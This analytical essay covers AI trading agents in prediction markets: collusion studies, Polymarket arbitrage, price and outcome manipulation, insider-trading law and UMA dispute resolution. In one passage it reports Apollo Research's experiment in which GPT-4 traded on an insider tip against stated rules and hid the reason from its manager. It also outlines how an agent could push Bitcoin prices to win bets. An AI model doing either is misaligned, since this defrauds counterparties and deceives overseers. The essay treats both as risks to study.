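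With a lot of random trading, the programs also earned more than they would have by competing, but without punishing anyone. The cause was a bias in how they learned, because luck changes the profit on large orders more than on small ones. After an unlucky loss, a program rated large orders as bad and stopped placing them, so no later results could correct its estimate. After a lucky win, it kept placing them until the average result corrected the estimate. Both programs drifted toward small orders. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism collusion through "artificial intelligence" and the second collusion through "artificial stupidity."

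The difference matters to an exchange because hiding recent prices might stop the punishment but wouldn't correct a learning bias. Correcting the bias requires an algorithm that gives old results more weight. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to calling either mechanism "collusion", because colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues deny that there is any agreement, communication or intent. His objection is fair as a point about blame, especially for programs that are merely too cautious. But both mechanisms do the same harm to someone who relies on the price as a forecast, because the price reflects less of what the traders know.

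### Whether language models collude

Several studies have found language-model agents keeping prices high, dividing up markets or coordinating their bids. Tran and Yu argue that high profits alone don't show collusion, because a crude habit can also produce them. To test directly for punishment, they copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively or cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions.

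No language model punished a rival in the trading market unless its prompt told it to, and the models that traded without further training earned no more than the competitive level. After training against copies of itself, one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. Its profits were 1.15 times the competitive level, which made it seem to have formed a cartel, but it traded the same way when it had no rival.

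In a separate market where firms set prices, GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to copy the rival's last price. When two copies of this model competed, they charged about twice their costs, and in four of nine training runs a copy that cut its price by 10% lost money. Matching each other's last price was enough to sustain high prices even though the models had not been trained to collude, but a copy could still profit from a small cut.

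The agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, while open models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs but never retaliated. An exchange that checked agents' reasoning for signs of collusion would raise many false alarms.

Neither set of results applies easily to a market with human traders. Dou and colleagues' programs all used the same algorithm, faced no new entrants, and needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their strategies to stabilize. No event contract lasts that long, so an operator would have to train agents in simulation first. Any informed newcomer, human or AI, could also profit by trading on the information that the restrained agents were holding back. The risk of such restraint seems greatest in thin markets where a few agents, perhaps copies of one model,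 are the only well-informed traders and meet again on similar contracts. In those markets, the learning bias is probably harder to eliminate than punishment, because agents that are all overly cautious don't need to monitor each other.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Some automated trading makes money without any forecast. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) estimated that traders made roughly $40 million from inconsistent prices on Polymarket, the figure mentioned earlier. They studied about 86 million orders in markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025.

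Traders can profit from mispriced contracts in markets with several outcomes, as well as by buying a "yes" and a "no" that together cost less than $1. Suppose one of three candidates must win, and their "yes" contracts cost 45, 40 and 20 cents, or $1.05 in total. The three "no" contracts then cost 55, 60 and 80 cents, or $1.95 in total. Two of them will pay $1 each, so a trader who buys all three earns 5 cents whoever wins.

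| Type of trade | Estimated profit |
| --- | --- |
| Buying "yes" and "no" on one question for under $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling "yes" and "no" on one question for over $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying every "yes" in a market with several outcomes | $11.1 million |
| Buying every "no" in a market with several outcomes | $17.3 million |
| Selling contracts in a market with several outcomes | $0.6 million |
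| Combining contracts from two related markets | $0.1 million |

Related markets, such as one on who wins a state and another on the margin, were the hardest to find. A language model compared 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election and marked 1,576 as dependent. An automatic check and a manual review cut these to 13.

To estimate profits, Saguillo and colleagues grouped the trades that each account made within about an hour. If the account ended up holding a full set of contracts for less than the set was certain to pay out, they counted the difference as arbitrage. This method probably counts some ordinary trading as arbitrage. For example, a person might buy "yes" at 40 cents, see good news lift the price, and buy "no" at 50 cents half an hour later. She has locked in 10 cents, but she risked a loss until she made the second purchase.

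The ten most successful accounts made $8.2 million, about a fifth of the total. The top account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, or about $500 per transaction. The researchers describe some of the big accounts as bot-like because they traded so often. Frequent trading suggests automation but doesn't prove it, and nothing in the data shows that language models were making the decisions.

Arbitrageurs profited from traders who had sold for too little or paid too much. Arbitrage made prices consistent with each other, but not necessarily accurate. For example, if three candidates are priced at 40, 35 and 25 cents, the prices add up to a dollar and leave no arbitrage profit, even if the third candidate is certain to win.

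### Who pays the fast traders

People who read prices without trading probably benefit from automated traders. Galanis cites research on financial markets in which algorithmic and high-frequency trading made trading easier and helped prices reflect information. The Jerusalem Post reports a study of prediction markets in which prices moved closer to the eventual result when skilled traders did more of the trading. Skilled traders aren't necessarily automated, though, and they may prefer markets that would have been accurate without them.

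Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied $67 billion of trading on Polymarket in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. In an interview for Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), three of the researchers said that about 40% of users were in profit. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones tended to accept existing offers. Programs have an advantage at posting offers because they can change hundreds of them within moments of a news report. A person who accepts an offer can't tell whether it comes from someone better informed.

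Polymarket may attract trading programs because it lets winners keep trading. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* notes that traditional sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who keep winning, while quantitative traders on Polymarket can rely on a steady supply of amateurs to trade with.

None of these studies separates human accounts from software accounts, so they don't show how much people lose to software. AI agents also lose money, as every model that traded on Kalshi in *Prediction Arena* did. Large profits are an unreliable sign of skill. In the study that The Jerusalem Post describes, only 12% of the biggest winners beat a simulation of pure luck, and about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. An operator who picks an agent from a list of top earners may therefore pick one that was only lucky.

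Fast traders could also make prices worse in the long run by discouraging research. Suppose a person spends $300 to learn that a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents. If she can quietly buy 10,000 contracts at an average of 54 cents, she expects to make $600 before subtracting the cost of the research. If programs notice her first 1,000 purchases and immediately push the price to 60 cents, she makes only about $100 and has lost $200 overall. The price becomes accurate sooner, but next time she won't do the research. Galanis cites a 2018 study of financial markets by Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can reduce information gathering in this way.

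Monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket grew more than 25-fold in the year to July 2026, and there is no sign yet that people are leaving these markets. But volume can rise even as individual traders quit, if new customers replace them or programs trade more with each other. Better AI traders will probably make it harder for everyone to profit. In Galanis's experiment, more capable agents earned more, but an agent earned less when the group it traded with was more capable on average.

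If amateurs left, their losses would no longer pay for skilled traders' research. Anyone who wanted the forecasts would then have to pay for them directly, for example by funding an automated market maker and accepting its losses.

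## Manipulating prices and events, and trading on secrets

Some people will knowingly lose money in a prediction market because a misleading price earns them more elsewhere. Their losses, like those of amateurs, can pay for other people's research. The argument that markets reward honesty assumes that traders have no outside interest in misleading prices.

"Manipulation" is a loose word for several kinds of abuse that work differently:

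- Price manipulation is trading to mislead the people who read the price. The manipulator expects to lose on the trade and gain elsewhere.
- Outcome manipulation is causing or preventing the event one has bet on. The winning bet pays for the effort.
- Insider trading is trading on information that one has a duty to keep confidential. It normally makes the price more accurate, and the harm falls on the owner of the secret and on whoever took the other side of the trade.

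A market on whether a product will launch on time could suffer all of them. A supplier that wants investors to expect a launch might buy "yes" contracts to raise the price. A manager who holds "no" contracts might delay the launch. An engineer who learns that the launch has slipped might sell before the company announces it. (Capturing the vote that settles a disputed outcome is a separate problem, because it corrupts the judges and leaves the product alone.)

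### How far a side interest moves the price

The trader in the automated market used earlier believed that an event had a 70% chance. With b = 100 and an opening price of 50 cents, she expected to make $8.23 by moving the price to 70 cents. Suppose she also gains $1 elsewhere for each percentage point that the price shows, perhaps because a campaign pays her for good odds to quote. If she moves the price to r, her expected gain in dollars is

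100 × [0.7 ln(r/0.5) + 0.3 ln((1 − r)/0.5)] + 100r.

The first part is her trading profit and the second is the outside payment. The total is highest where r − 0.7 = r(1 − r), which simplifies to r² = 0.7, so she sets the price at 0.837. She gives up $5.75 in expected trading profit and collects an extra $13.67 from the outside payment.

| Outside gain per point | Price she sets | Expected trading profit given up | Extra outside gain |
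| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | 0.720 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| $1 | 0.837 | $5.75 | $13.67 |
| $5 | 0.948 | $31.21 | $123.86 |

Any side interest, even one much smaller than the bet, distorts the price slightly, because a small exaggeration costs the trader so little. Assuming that no outside interest outweighs the bet is therefore not enough to prevent distortion. A deeper market reduces the distortion. If b were 10,000, the trader who gains $1 per point would stop at 70.2 cents.

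Another trader who believes the probability is 70% and finds the price at 0.837 expects to make exactly $5.75 by moving it back, the same amount the manipulator gives up. Her trade therefore gives others an incentive to correct the price.

### Hanson's case for manipulators

In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that this reward makes manipulators good for accuracy. Traders who expect to profit at a manipulator's expense trade more and do more research, so the price reflects more information than if nobody had wanted to manipulate it. He accepts that a manipulator's purchase raises the price at the time, but argues that the chance of a manipulator being present makes the price more accurate on average, across everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know.

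Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. If the other traders expect the manipulator to push the price up by five points on average, they subtract five points, so the average target has no effect on prices. They can't subtract the unpredictable part of the push, which works like random trading. Informed traders profit from random trading, so the prospect of more of it gives them a reason to learn more.

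This argument assumes, among other things, that the manipulator's trades are unrelated to the facts. A campaign that always wants its candidate to look strong fits this assumption well enough, but someone who knows the truth and wants to hide it will always push the price away from it.

The other traders also have to suspect manipulation. If they mistake the manipulator for a well-informed buyer, they will buy too instead of correcting the price. They also need enough money to trade against her.

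Traders also have to find out what the right price is, and a reward of $5.75 won't pay for an hour of research. In a market with b = 10,000 and a manipulator who gains $100 per point, correcting the same distortion would earn $575. Hanson was writing about coal and oil companies that might manipulate a market on climate change. His argument is strongest in a case like that, where the manipulator is rich and obvious and many people watch the market. It is much weaker for a small distortion in one of the thousands of markets that hardly anyone watches.

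The argument is also about average accuracy. A government that checks a price only once, on the day it makes a decision, may do so just after a manipulator has pushed it. Hanson acknowledges that the theory rests on assumptions and that the experiments don't cover every case.

### Manipulators in the laboratory

Early experiments supported Hanson. In one from 2006, some traders earned a bonus for a high median price. The other traders knew that these traders wanted to raise the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues) added observers who could not trade and had to forecast an asset's value from the market. Manipulators earned more if the observers' forecasts matched a target. They tried to move prices, but this did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

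Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, designed an experiment that favored the manipulator. Eight ordinary traders each received a private hint about which of two events would occur, and each hint was right two times in three. The manipulator knew which event would occur and held a third of the money in the market. Her pay depended only on how much the observers bet on the wrong event, not on her trading profits.

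Without a manipulator, the average price in each round had a correlation of 0.69 with the probability that all eight hints together implied. The correlation was 0.59 in a version with more cash and no manipulator, and 0.02 in the version with manipulators, where observers could learn almost nothing from the price. The standing offers to buy and sell remained informative, because the manipulators mainly affected completed trades. The sample is small, since each version ran only once, for 20 rounds. The result broke the theory's premises more than it contradicted the theory, because this manipulator knew the truth and had far more money than any individual trader.

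An operator could create such a manipulator with a sentence in a prompt, as the adversarial agents in the simulated markets described earlier show.

Earlier experiments also had several manipulators at once, and Deck and colleagues note that each would have preferred the others to pay for the manipulation. A single operator running many agents does not have this free-rider problem.

### Manipulated prices that lasted for weeks

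The largest field experiment on manipulation found that real markets recover from it more slowly than researchers used to think. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran the experiment on 817 markets at Manifold, where users create the markets and trade in the site's own currency, which they could convert into charity donations. The researchers chose at random whether to use bets to push a price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone.

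Right after the bets, the price changes in markets pushed up and markets pushed down differed by ten points. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders therefore undid about a quarter of the manipulation in the first week and only 44% of it in two months.

Rasooly and Rozzi bet only in markets that cost about $2 or less to move, and the average market had 27 traders. Prices recovered by 33% in a week in markets with more traders than the median, and by 17% in the rest. Recovery was also faster when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question (47% against 23%), though this difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment on 110 markets, which used a currency that traders could redeem for dollars, prices again recovered only partly within a week. They seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, perhaps because the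 markets in the second were busier.

These results and Hanson's theorem can both be right, because the experiment measured how long an unexpected push to the price lasts, while the theorem is about what traders do when they expect pushes. A leftover error of less than four points also has little effect on a market's average accuracy, but it can move a headline figure from just under 50% to just over it, which may be all a campaign wants. A real manipulator could do better than the researchers by betting repeatedly and varying the size of the bets.

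It is less clear what would happen in a market worth millions. More traders watch such a market, but Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a manipulated price change of a given size might last longer there, because it costs more to reverse and because traders are more likely to think a very expensive trade was made by someone well informed.

### When the correcting traders trust the price

Whether a manipulated price recovers depends heavily on how much traders believe it. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market in which each trader's belief becomes

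λ × (market price) + (1 − λ) × (own estimate).

When λ was 0, traders ignored the price and undid about 40% of a five-point push. When λ was 1, they undid none of it, because they had adopted the manipulated price as their own opinion.

Suppose a manipulator moves a price from 50% to 60% in the automated market with b = 100, and an AI agent's own evidence says 50%. If the agent ignores the price when forming its estimate, it expects to make $2.04 by moving the price back to 50%. If it gives the price 80% of the weight, its estimate becomes 58%, and it expects to make only 8 cents by moving the price there. A fee like Kalshi's would take almost all of that, and an agent told to trade only when it has a clear advantage would not trade.

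A human trader can also trust a manipulated price and stay out of the market, but human traders differ in how much they trust a price. Copies of one model probably give it similar weight, so if one copy stays out, the others may too. With no one trading against it, the manipulated price then looks more credible to the next agent.

Agents can't solve this by ignoring prices altogether, because they would then learn nothing from well-informed traders, whose purchases look just like a manipulator's.

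AI agents also have an advantage in correcting manipulated prices, because they can check thousands of small markets every hour for odd prices, which few people will do. They can also compare a price with other exchanges and forecasting sites, as long as those aren't repeating the manipulated number. It would be sensible for the operator to make the agent write down its own estimate before it sees the price. Automation alone isn't enough, since the researchers' effects on prices at Manifold lasted even though bots looking for mispriced contracts did much of the trading there.

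Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that well-placed comments might also move prices, which would let manipulators influence a market without trading. A language model can write thousands of such comments.

### Pushing Bitcoin to win a five-minute bet

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of outcome manipulation on a large exchange. It studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window begins every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single reading of a price that combined many exchanges. Prices on those exchanges stay so close together that a large trade on the biggest, Binance, could often decide the outcome when Bitcoin was near its starting price.

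Someone who holds "up" contracts can therefore buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds, win the bet, and sell the Bitcoin afterward. The push pays if

(contracts held) × (increase in the chance of winning) > (cost of the push).

For a trader with 10,000 contracts, raising the chance of winning from 1% to 34% is worth $3,300. She can lose almost that much on her Bitcoin trades and still expect to profit overall.

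Dai and colleagues found the patterns that such trading should produce. After the contract launched on February 12, 2026, one-sided buying or selling on Binance in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract was close to even odds, when a push is most likely to change the outcome. About a quarter of the price movement in these close cases, and a tenth in the others, reversed within ten seconds, which would not usually happen if real news had moved the price.

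They then selected the 10% of windows in which the final burst of trading on Binance was largest relative to the rest of the window. When the burst went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance ten seconds earlier, that side lost 34% of the time. In ordinary windows, such a side lost 1% of the time.

That comparison shows that late trades can decide the bet, but it doesn't prove anyone's motive, because any large burst of buying raises the price. The main innocent explanation is hedging by a dealer who has sold "up" contracts and buys Bitcoin to protect against a loss. But a dealer has little to hedge when a contract is almost certain to pay or almost certain not to, and pushes reversed the expected outcome of many such contracts. A dealer would also tend to buy gradually as the risk built up.

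Polymarket changed the settlement rule on August 14, which allowed a better test. From then on, the contract settled on the average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as much as before. The table shows how often the underdog won, as a share of windows, with and without a large late push in its favor.

| Market's confidence in the favorite | Single price, with push | Single price, ordinary | Average price, with push | Average price, ordinary |
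| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60% | 66% | 40% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70% | 59% | 32% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80% | 49% | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90% | 49% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 90–100% | 27% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Under the new rule, pushes no longer helped the underdog, and the extra trading on Binance mostly disappeared. Hedging or reactions to news would not easily explain the timing.

The estimates of who profited are less certain. Dai and colleagues classified a wallet as a manipulator's if it had traded in at least five of the windows with large pushes and made at least $2,000 in them in total. Between February and April, 821 wallets met both criteria. They made $8.2 million in those windows and roughly broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Because the researchers selected wallets based on their profits, some of the owners were probably just lucky.

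A group of 921 wallets chosen in the same way made $7.4 million from pushed windows in the 79 days before the rule changed, and $8,000 in a similar period afterward. Traders selected for past success usually do worse later, but luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

A simple program could do all of this, and the wallet records don't show that an AI agent was involved. The episode matters for AI agents mainly because the strategy needs no secret information. An agent with accounts on both exchanges and an instruction to maximize profit could discover the strategy without a hint from its operator.

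Averaging made the push unprofitable for any trader, whatever its motives, so nobody had to identify the manipulators. A longer contract also helps, since the extra trading at the close was only about 7% for Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract. Dai and colleagues also suggest limiting how many contracts one trader can hold, which would shrink the first term in the formula above if each limit covered all of a trader's accounts.

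### Events that one person controls

The outcomes of many contracts are easier to rig than the price of Bitcoin. US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation." Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a law firm's guide, notes that the CFTC considers contracts especially vulnerable if one person or a few people control the event. In September 2026 the CFTC warned about contracts on what a person will say. The speaker, or a friend who writes the speech, can determine the outcome of such a contract by including a single word.

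An outsider can influence these events too. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an executive mentions a rival company during a public call, and its price is 20 cents. A trader buys 1,000 contracts at an average of 25 cents, then submits a question about the rival that raises the chance of a mention to 40%. The contracts cost $250 and are now worth $400 on average. Most people wouldn't spend a day looking for a trade that makes $150 on average, but an agent that can search contracts, write emails and submit questions might find and carry out the trade for a few dollars.

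There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent causing an event to win a bet on it. The concern is that agents could do this at scale. Small markets used to be fairly safe because manipulating them wasn't worth a person's time, but that protection weakens as agents become cheaper to run. Agents could also try many inexpensive interventions at once and need only a few to succeed. A forecast that changes the outcome merely because people read it is harder to prevent, but it leaves a public record, unlike a thousand private emails sent to influence the outcome.

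Exchanges can refuse contracts that a single remark would settle, which are the easiest to manipulate, or cap positions on them so low that interference isn't worthwhile. Either measure would sacrifice little useful information, since few people need a forecast of whether an executive will use a particular word.

### Trading on secrets

Insider trading is awkward for the theory because it can satisfy every premise of the argument for honest markets. Suppose the engineer learns that the chance of an on-time launch has fallen from 70% to 10%. In the automated market with b = 100, she expects to make about $79 by moving the price from 70 cents to 10 cents. She reports exactly what she believes, and everyone who reads the price is better informed.

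The objection is that the information wasn't hers to sell. Her employer may have wanted to warn its customers first, and it will share less with its engineers if they trade on what they learn. The people who trade against her also lose to someone they couldn't have beaten through research, and if this happens often, they will leave or demand better prices. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a trade-off for regulators, because rules that stop people from exploiting stolen information can also discourage the legitimate research that makes prices accurate.

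Under the misappropriation theory in US law, it is wrong to use confidential information in breach of a duty of trust to its source. Dechert reports that the CFTC's enforcement staff applies this theory to event contracts. The engineer owes her employer such a duty, but an analyst who counts the trucks leaving the factory does not and may trade on the count. Commodity law also generally lets a business trade on what it knows about itself, because a farmer who hedges a poor harvest does this.

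The CFTC relies on Rule 180.1, which forbids intentional or reckless fraud in connection with the contracts it regulates. The agency completed the rule in 2011 and modeled it on Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule for securities (de Silva, 2026, *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*). Lawyers disagree about how well the rule fits prediction markets. It is harder to say who owns the knowledge that a senator plans to miss a vote than who owns the details of a customer's order. If nobody owns that knowledge, someone who trades on it may not be breaching any duty.

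The agency insists that the rule applies, and its enforcement director, David Miller, made this the subject of his first public remarks (Chepkova, 2026, *CFTC Says Prediction Markets Are Derivatives, Not Gambling*). The Futures and Derivatives Law Report's *CFTC Misappropriation Enforcement, Confidentiality Governance, and Compliance Controls for Prediction Markets* describes how the agency extended an older kind of case to the new markets. In January 2026 a federal court in Texas approved an order requiring Matthew Clark to pay more than $14 million for misusing an employer's confidential information about large private trades and steering business to others for kickbacks. The case did not involve event contracts, but a month later the enforcement staff issued an advisory saying that the same principle covered them. Polymarket updated its own rules on market integrity in March.

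Exchanges are responsible for much of the daily policing. A March 2026 CFTC advisory reminded them to monitor all trading in real time, investigate anomalies and discipline offenders, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. To do that, they need to know who their customers are. In June, the CFTC proposed that exchanges collect each customer's occupation and employer, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*, and a customer-information rule followed in November.

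Knowing where traders work helps an exchange notice when a manufacturer's employee bets on that company's launch. This helps less with AI agents, which may have access to secrets unrelated to their owners' jobs. For example, a freelance bookkeeper might use the same agent to read clients' files and to trade. To detect trading on those files, an exchange would have to ask what data the agent can access.

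### Whose intent counts when an agent trades

An agent may trade on a secret without being told to. In 2023 the safety organization Apollo Research gave GPT-4 control of a simulated stock portfolio at a firm that was under pressure to improve its results. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but when a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger, it bought the stock in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the researchers built the scenario to tempt it, so the experiment can't show how often current agents would do this. It does show that an operator's wish for profit can be enough to lead an agent to break the rules.

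If a person had made that trade, the law would ask what the person knew and intended. With an agent, the answer depends on what the people around it did:

- If the operator gives the agent a confidential memo and tells it to trade, the agent is just a tool, and the operator's own intent and duty settle the matter.
- If the operator connects a trading agent to confidential files and takes no precautions, the operator may have been reckless, which is enough under Rule 180.1. As examples of unprompted misconduct become better known, it gets harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the trade.
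- If the operator kept the files separate and the agent got around the barrier, it may be that no person intended the trade or was reckless about it. The rule then has nobody obvious to punish.

The Commodity Exchange Act makes employers responsible for what their employees and other agents do within the scope of their work. But Congress wrote that provision with people and firms in mind, and it is unclear whether a court would apply it to software, or whether anything inside a model could count as the intent that the offense requires. The traditional charge of price manipulation is even harder to prove. It generally requires that someone meant to create an artificial price, but the operator of an agent that learned to push Bitcoin's price in the last ten seconds might never have heard of the strategy.

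The misappropriation theory may also fail to cover an agent that trades on a confidential document it found on a badly secured website. The theory depends on a duty to the source of the information, and the agent's operator may never have dealt with the document's owner. Other laws, such as those on computer intrusion, might apply.

Leaving trades on confidential information unpunished when no person knew about them would reward operators for knowing as little as possible about what their agents do. An operator could tell an agent to maximize profit, give it wide access to files and never read its logs. Exchanges can remove much of this incentive through their own rules, without having to prove what the agent intended. They can hold the account's owner responsible for every order and take back the profit from any trade that used confidential information, even if no person knew about it. The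 loss then falls on someone who can restrict the agent's access to files.

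## Who decides what happened

A prediction market pays bets according to a ruling on what happened, and the ruling can differ from the event. In the last days of May 2026, the company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin but disclosed the sale only on June 1. A Polymarket contract on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31 drew more than $60 million in trading. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, one side argued that the sale counted because it took place before the deadline, while Polymarket held that nothing public had confirmed it in time. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that traders sued over the resulting "no" ruling. A trader who learned of the sale in May and bought "yes" contracts would have lost money despite being right about the event.

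Suppose a trader believes an event has probability p. She expects a "yes" ruling with probability a if the event happened and b if it didn't. A "yes" contract is then worth

pa + (1 − p)b,

and her most profitable move is to bring the price there instead of to p. If she is 99% sure that Strategy sold bitcoin, but sees only a 5% chance that the judges will count a sale disclosed late, she should set the price at about 5%. She is reporting an honest probability of the ruling, which tells readers almost nothing about the sale.

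The same is true of the other incentives described so far. Scoring rules, contests between forecasters and training on resolved questions all reward a forecaster for predicting the recorded outcome, and a slashable deposit deters only what the judges will punish. Occasional random mistakes in judging do little harm, but mistakes that traders can predict or cause are more dangerous.

### How UMA settles a contract

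Polymarket's main resolution oracle is UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed outcomes. Polymarket's documentation and UMA's *DVM 2.0* describe the procedure:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
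3. A dispute starts a second round, with a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to the token holders.
4. The two sides present evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Token holders have 24 hours to submit hidden votes and another 24 to reveal them. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens staked. At least 5 million tokens must take part, and holders of 65% of all staked tokens must agree, or the vote rolls over to another round.
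6. Anyone who voted for the losing side, or didn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake to the winning side.

A disputed market takes four to six days to settle. A Polymarket spokeswoman said only 0.2% of contracts go to a vote. She was responding to a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Mint republished as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*.

Most Polymarket markets now accept proposed outcomes only from approved addresses, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, although Polymarket's documentation says anyone can propose one. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed the separate contract that makes this restriction possible. To qualify, an address needs a record of accurate proposals, including at least five in the past six months, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. There were 177 approved addresses in November 2025. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update*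 (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month of the restriction. Contracts on short-term price movements, such as the five-minute Bitcoin bet, bypass UMA and settle automatically.

Anyone can still dispute a proposal, so a trader who wants to overturn a correct one can force a vote by risking at most two bonds ($1,500 in total).

The 65% requirement is also new. When UMA proposed raising it from 50%, its analysis found that the change would have affected only 6 of that year's 291 votes. The higher threshold makes it harder to force a wrong result, but it also lets holders of just over 35% of the staked tokens block any result, including a correct one. According to Polymarket Guide, Polymarket can intervene if repeated votes cause too much delay.

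The penalty for a wrong vote is tiny. UMA set it so that someone who staked tokens and never voted would roughly break even after staking rewards. A voter with $10,000 staked loses $10, and avoiding that loss hardly justifies an hour of reading evidence. A voter with $1 million staked loses $1,000, but if she also holds 50,000 contracts on the side that ought to lose, winning the vote is worth $50,000 to her. Voting dishonestly then pays if it raises that side's chances by more than about two percentage points.

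### Why voters usually choose the truth

Since UMA pays voters for agreeing with each other, each voter tries to guess what the others will choose. The truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to converge on, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives two further reasons for honesty. If an attacker buys tokens and votes for a false outcome, other holders can expect to profit by voting against it if they think enough others will too. Token holders also want people to keep trusting UMA, because the token loses value if Polymarket replaces UMA.

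Many disputes are also easy to settle. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in a ruling of "too early," meaning someone had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed it.

Polymarket can also publish a clarification during a dispute. Astral Codex Ten reports that voters almost always follow it, because each expects the others to. Polymarket therefore strongly influences these rulings, even though its terms of service disclaim responsibility for disputes.

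Voters have more trouble when the rules allow two readings. Traders bet over $100 million on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit. News organizations disagreed over whether the jacket he wore was a suit, and voters changed sides several times before settling on "no." In June 2026, a market on peace with Iran, with $345 million in trading, stalled over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). In such cases, a voter learns more from guessing what the largest token holders think than from rereading the rules.

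Rahman and colleagues found that the top five wallets control 45.6% of UMA votes and the top 13 control more than 65%. If these wallets stake all their tokens and vote together, the top five can block any result and the top 13 can impose one. Fewer people may be involved, since one person can own several wallets. Rahman and colleagues also warn of a spiral in which a successful attack lowers the token's price, making the next attack cheaper.

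Many voters also bet on the markets they judge. The Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that at least one voter had a financial stake in nearly one in five disputes over a year. Barron's (2026) checked a random sample of 50 votes from a four-month period and found voters with active bets in 36 of them. The two rates differ widely, perhaps because the analysts covered different periods and matched wallets to accounts in different ways.

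Barron's found that the voters sided with their bets in all 36 cases. This doesn't prove corruption, because someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "no" will bet on it and vote for it. A better test would be whether voters with bets back the weaker case more often than voters without them.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

The best-known failure is a market from March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. People traded about $7 million on it. Between March 24 and 25, the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%, although the two countries had signed nothing, and the market then paid the people who held "yes."

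Astral Codex Ten gives the fullest account of how this happened. In February the two governments seemed to reach a deal, but UMA's voters decided that it didn't count, and the deal then collapsed. In March a group of "yes" holders tried again, arguing that the February deal had qualified. They chose a time when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. Two minutes before the vote closed, a Polymarket employee announced that the answer should be "no." That left too little time for voters to switch, so Polymarket changed its recommendation to "yes," and the final vote was 99% "yes."

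Other accounts put more weight on a single large holder. Crypto Valley Journal reports that one actor used 25% of the voting power. Jakobson, in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, also attributes the result to one large token holder. Malwa, in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports that many users suspected this. The accounts are compatible, because a quarter of the votes wasn't enough to win but could have persuaded other voters that "yes" would win.

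Nobody has publicly identified who profited. The $7 million overstates what anyone could have made, because it counts every trade, including resales of the same contracts. But a trader who bought $1,000 of contracts at 9 cents would have collected about $11,100. A proposer who held 10,000 "yes" contracts could risk a $750 bond on a false proposal to gain $10,000, which is worthwhile if the proposal has more than a 7% chance of succeeding.

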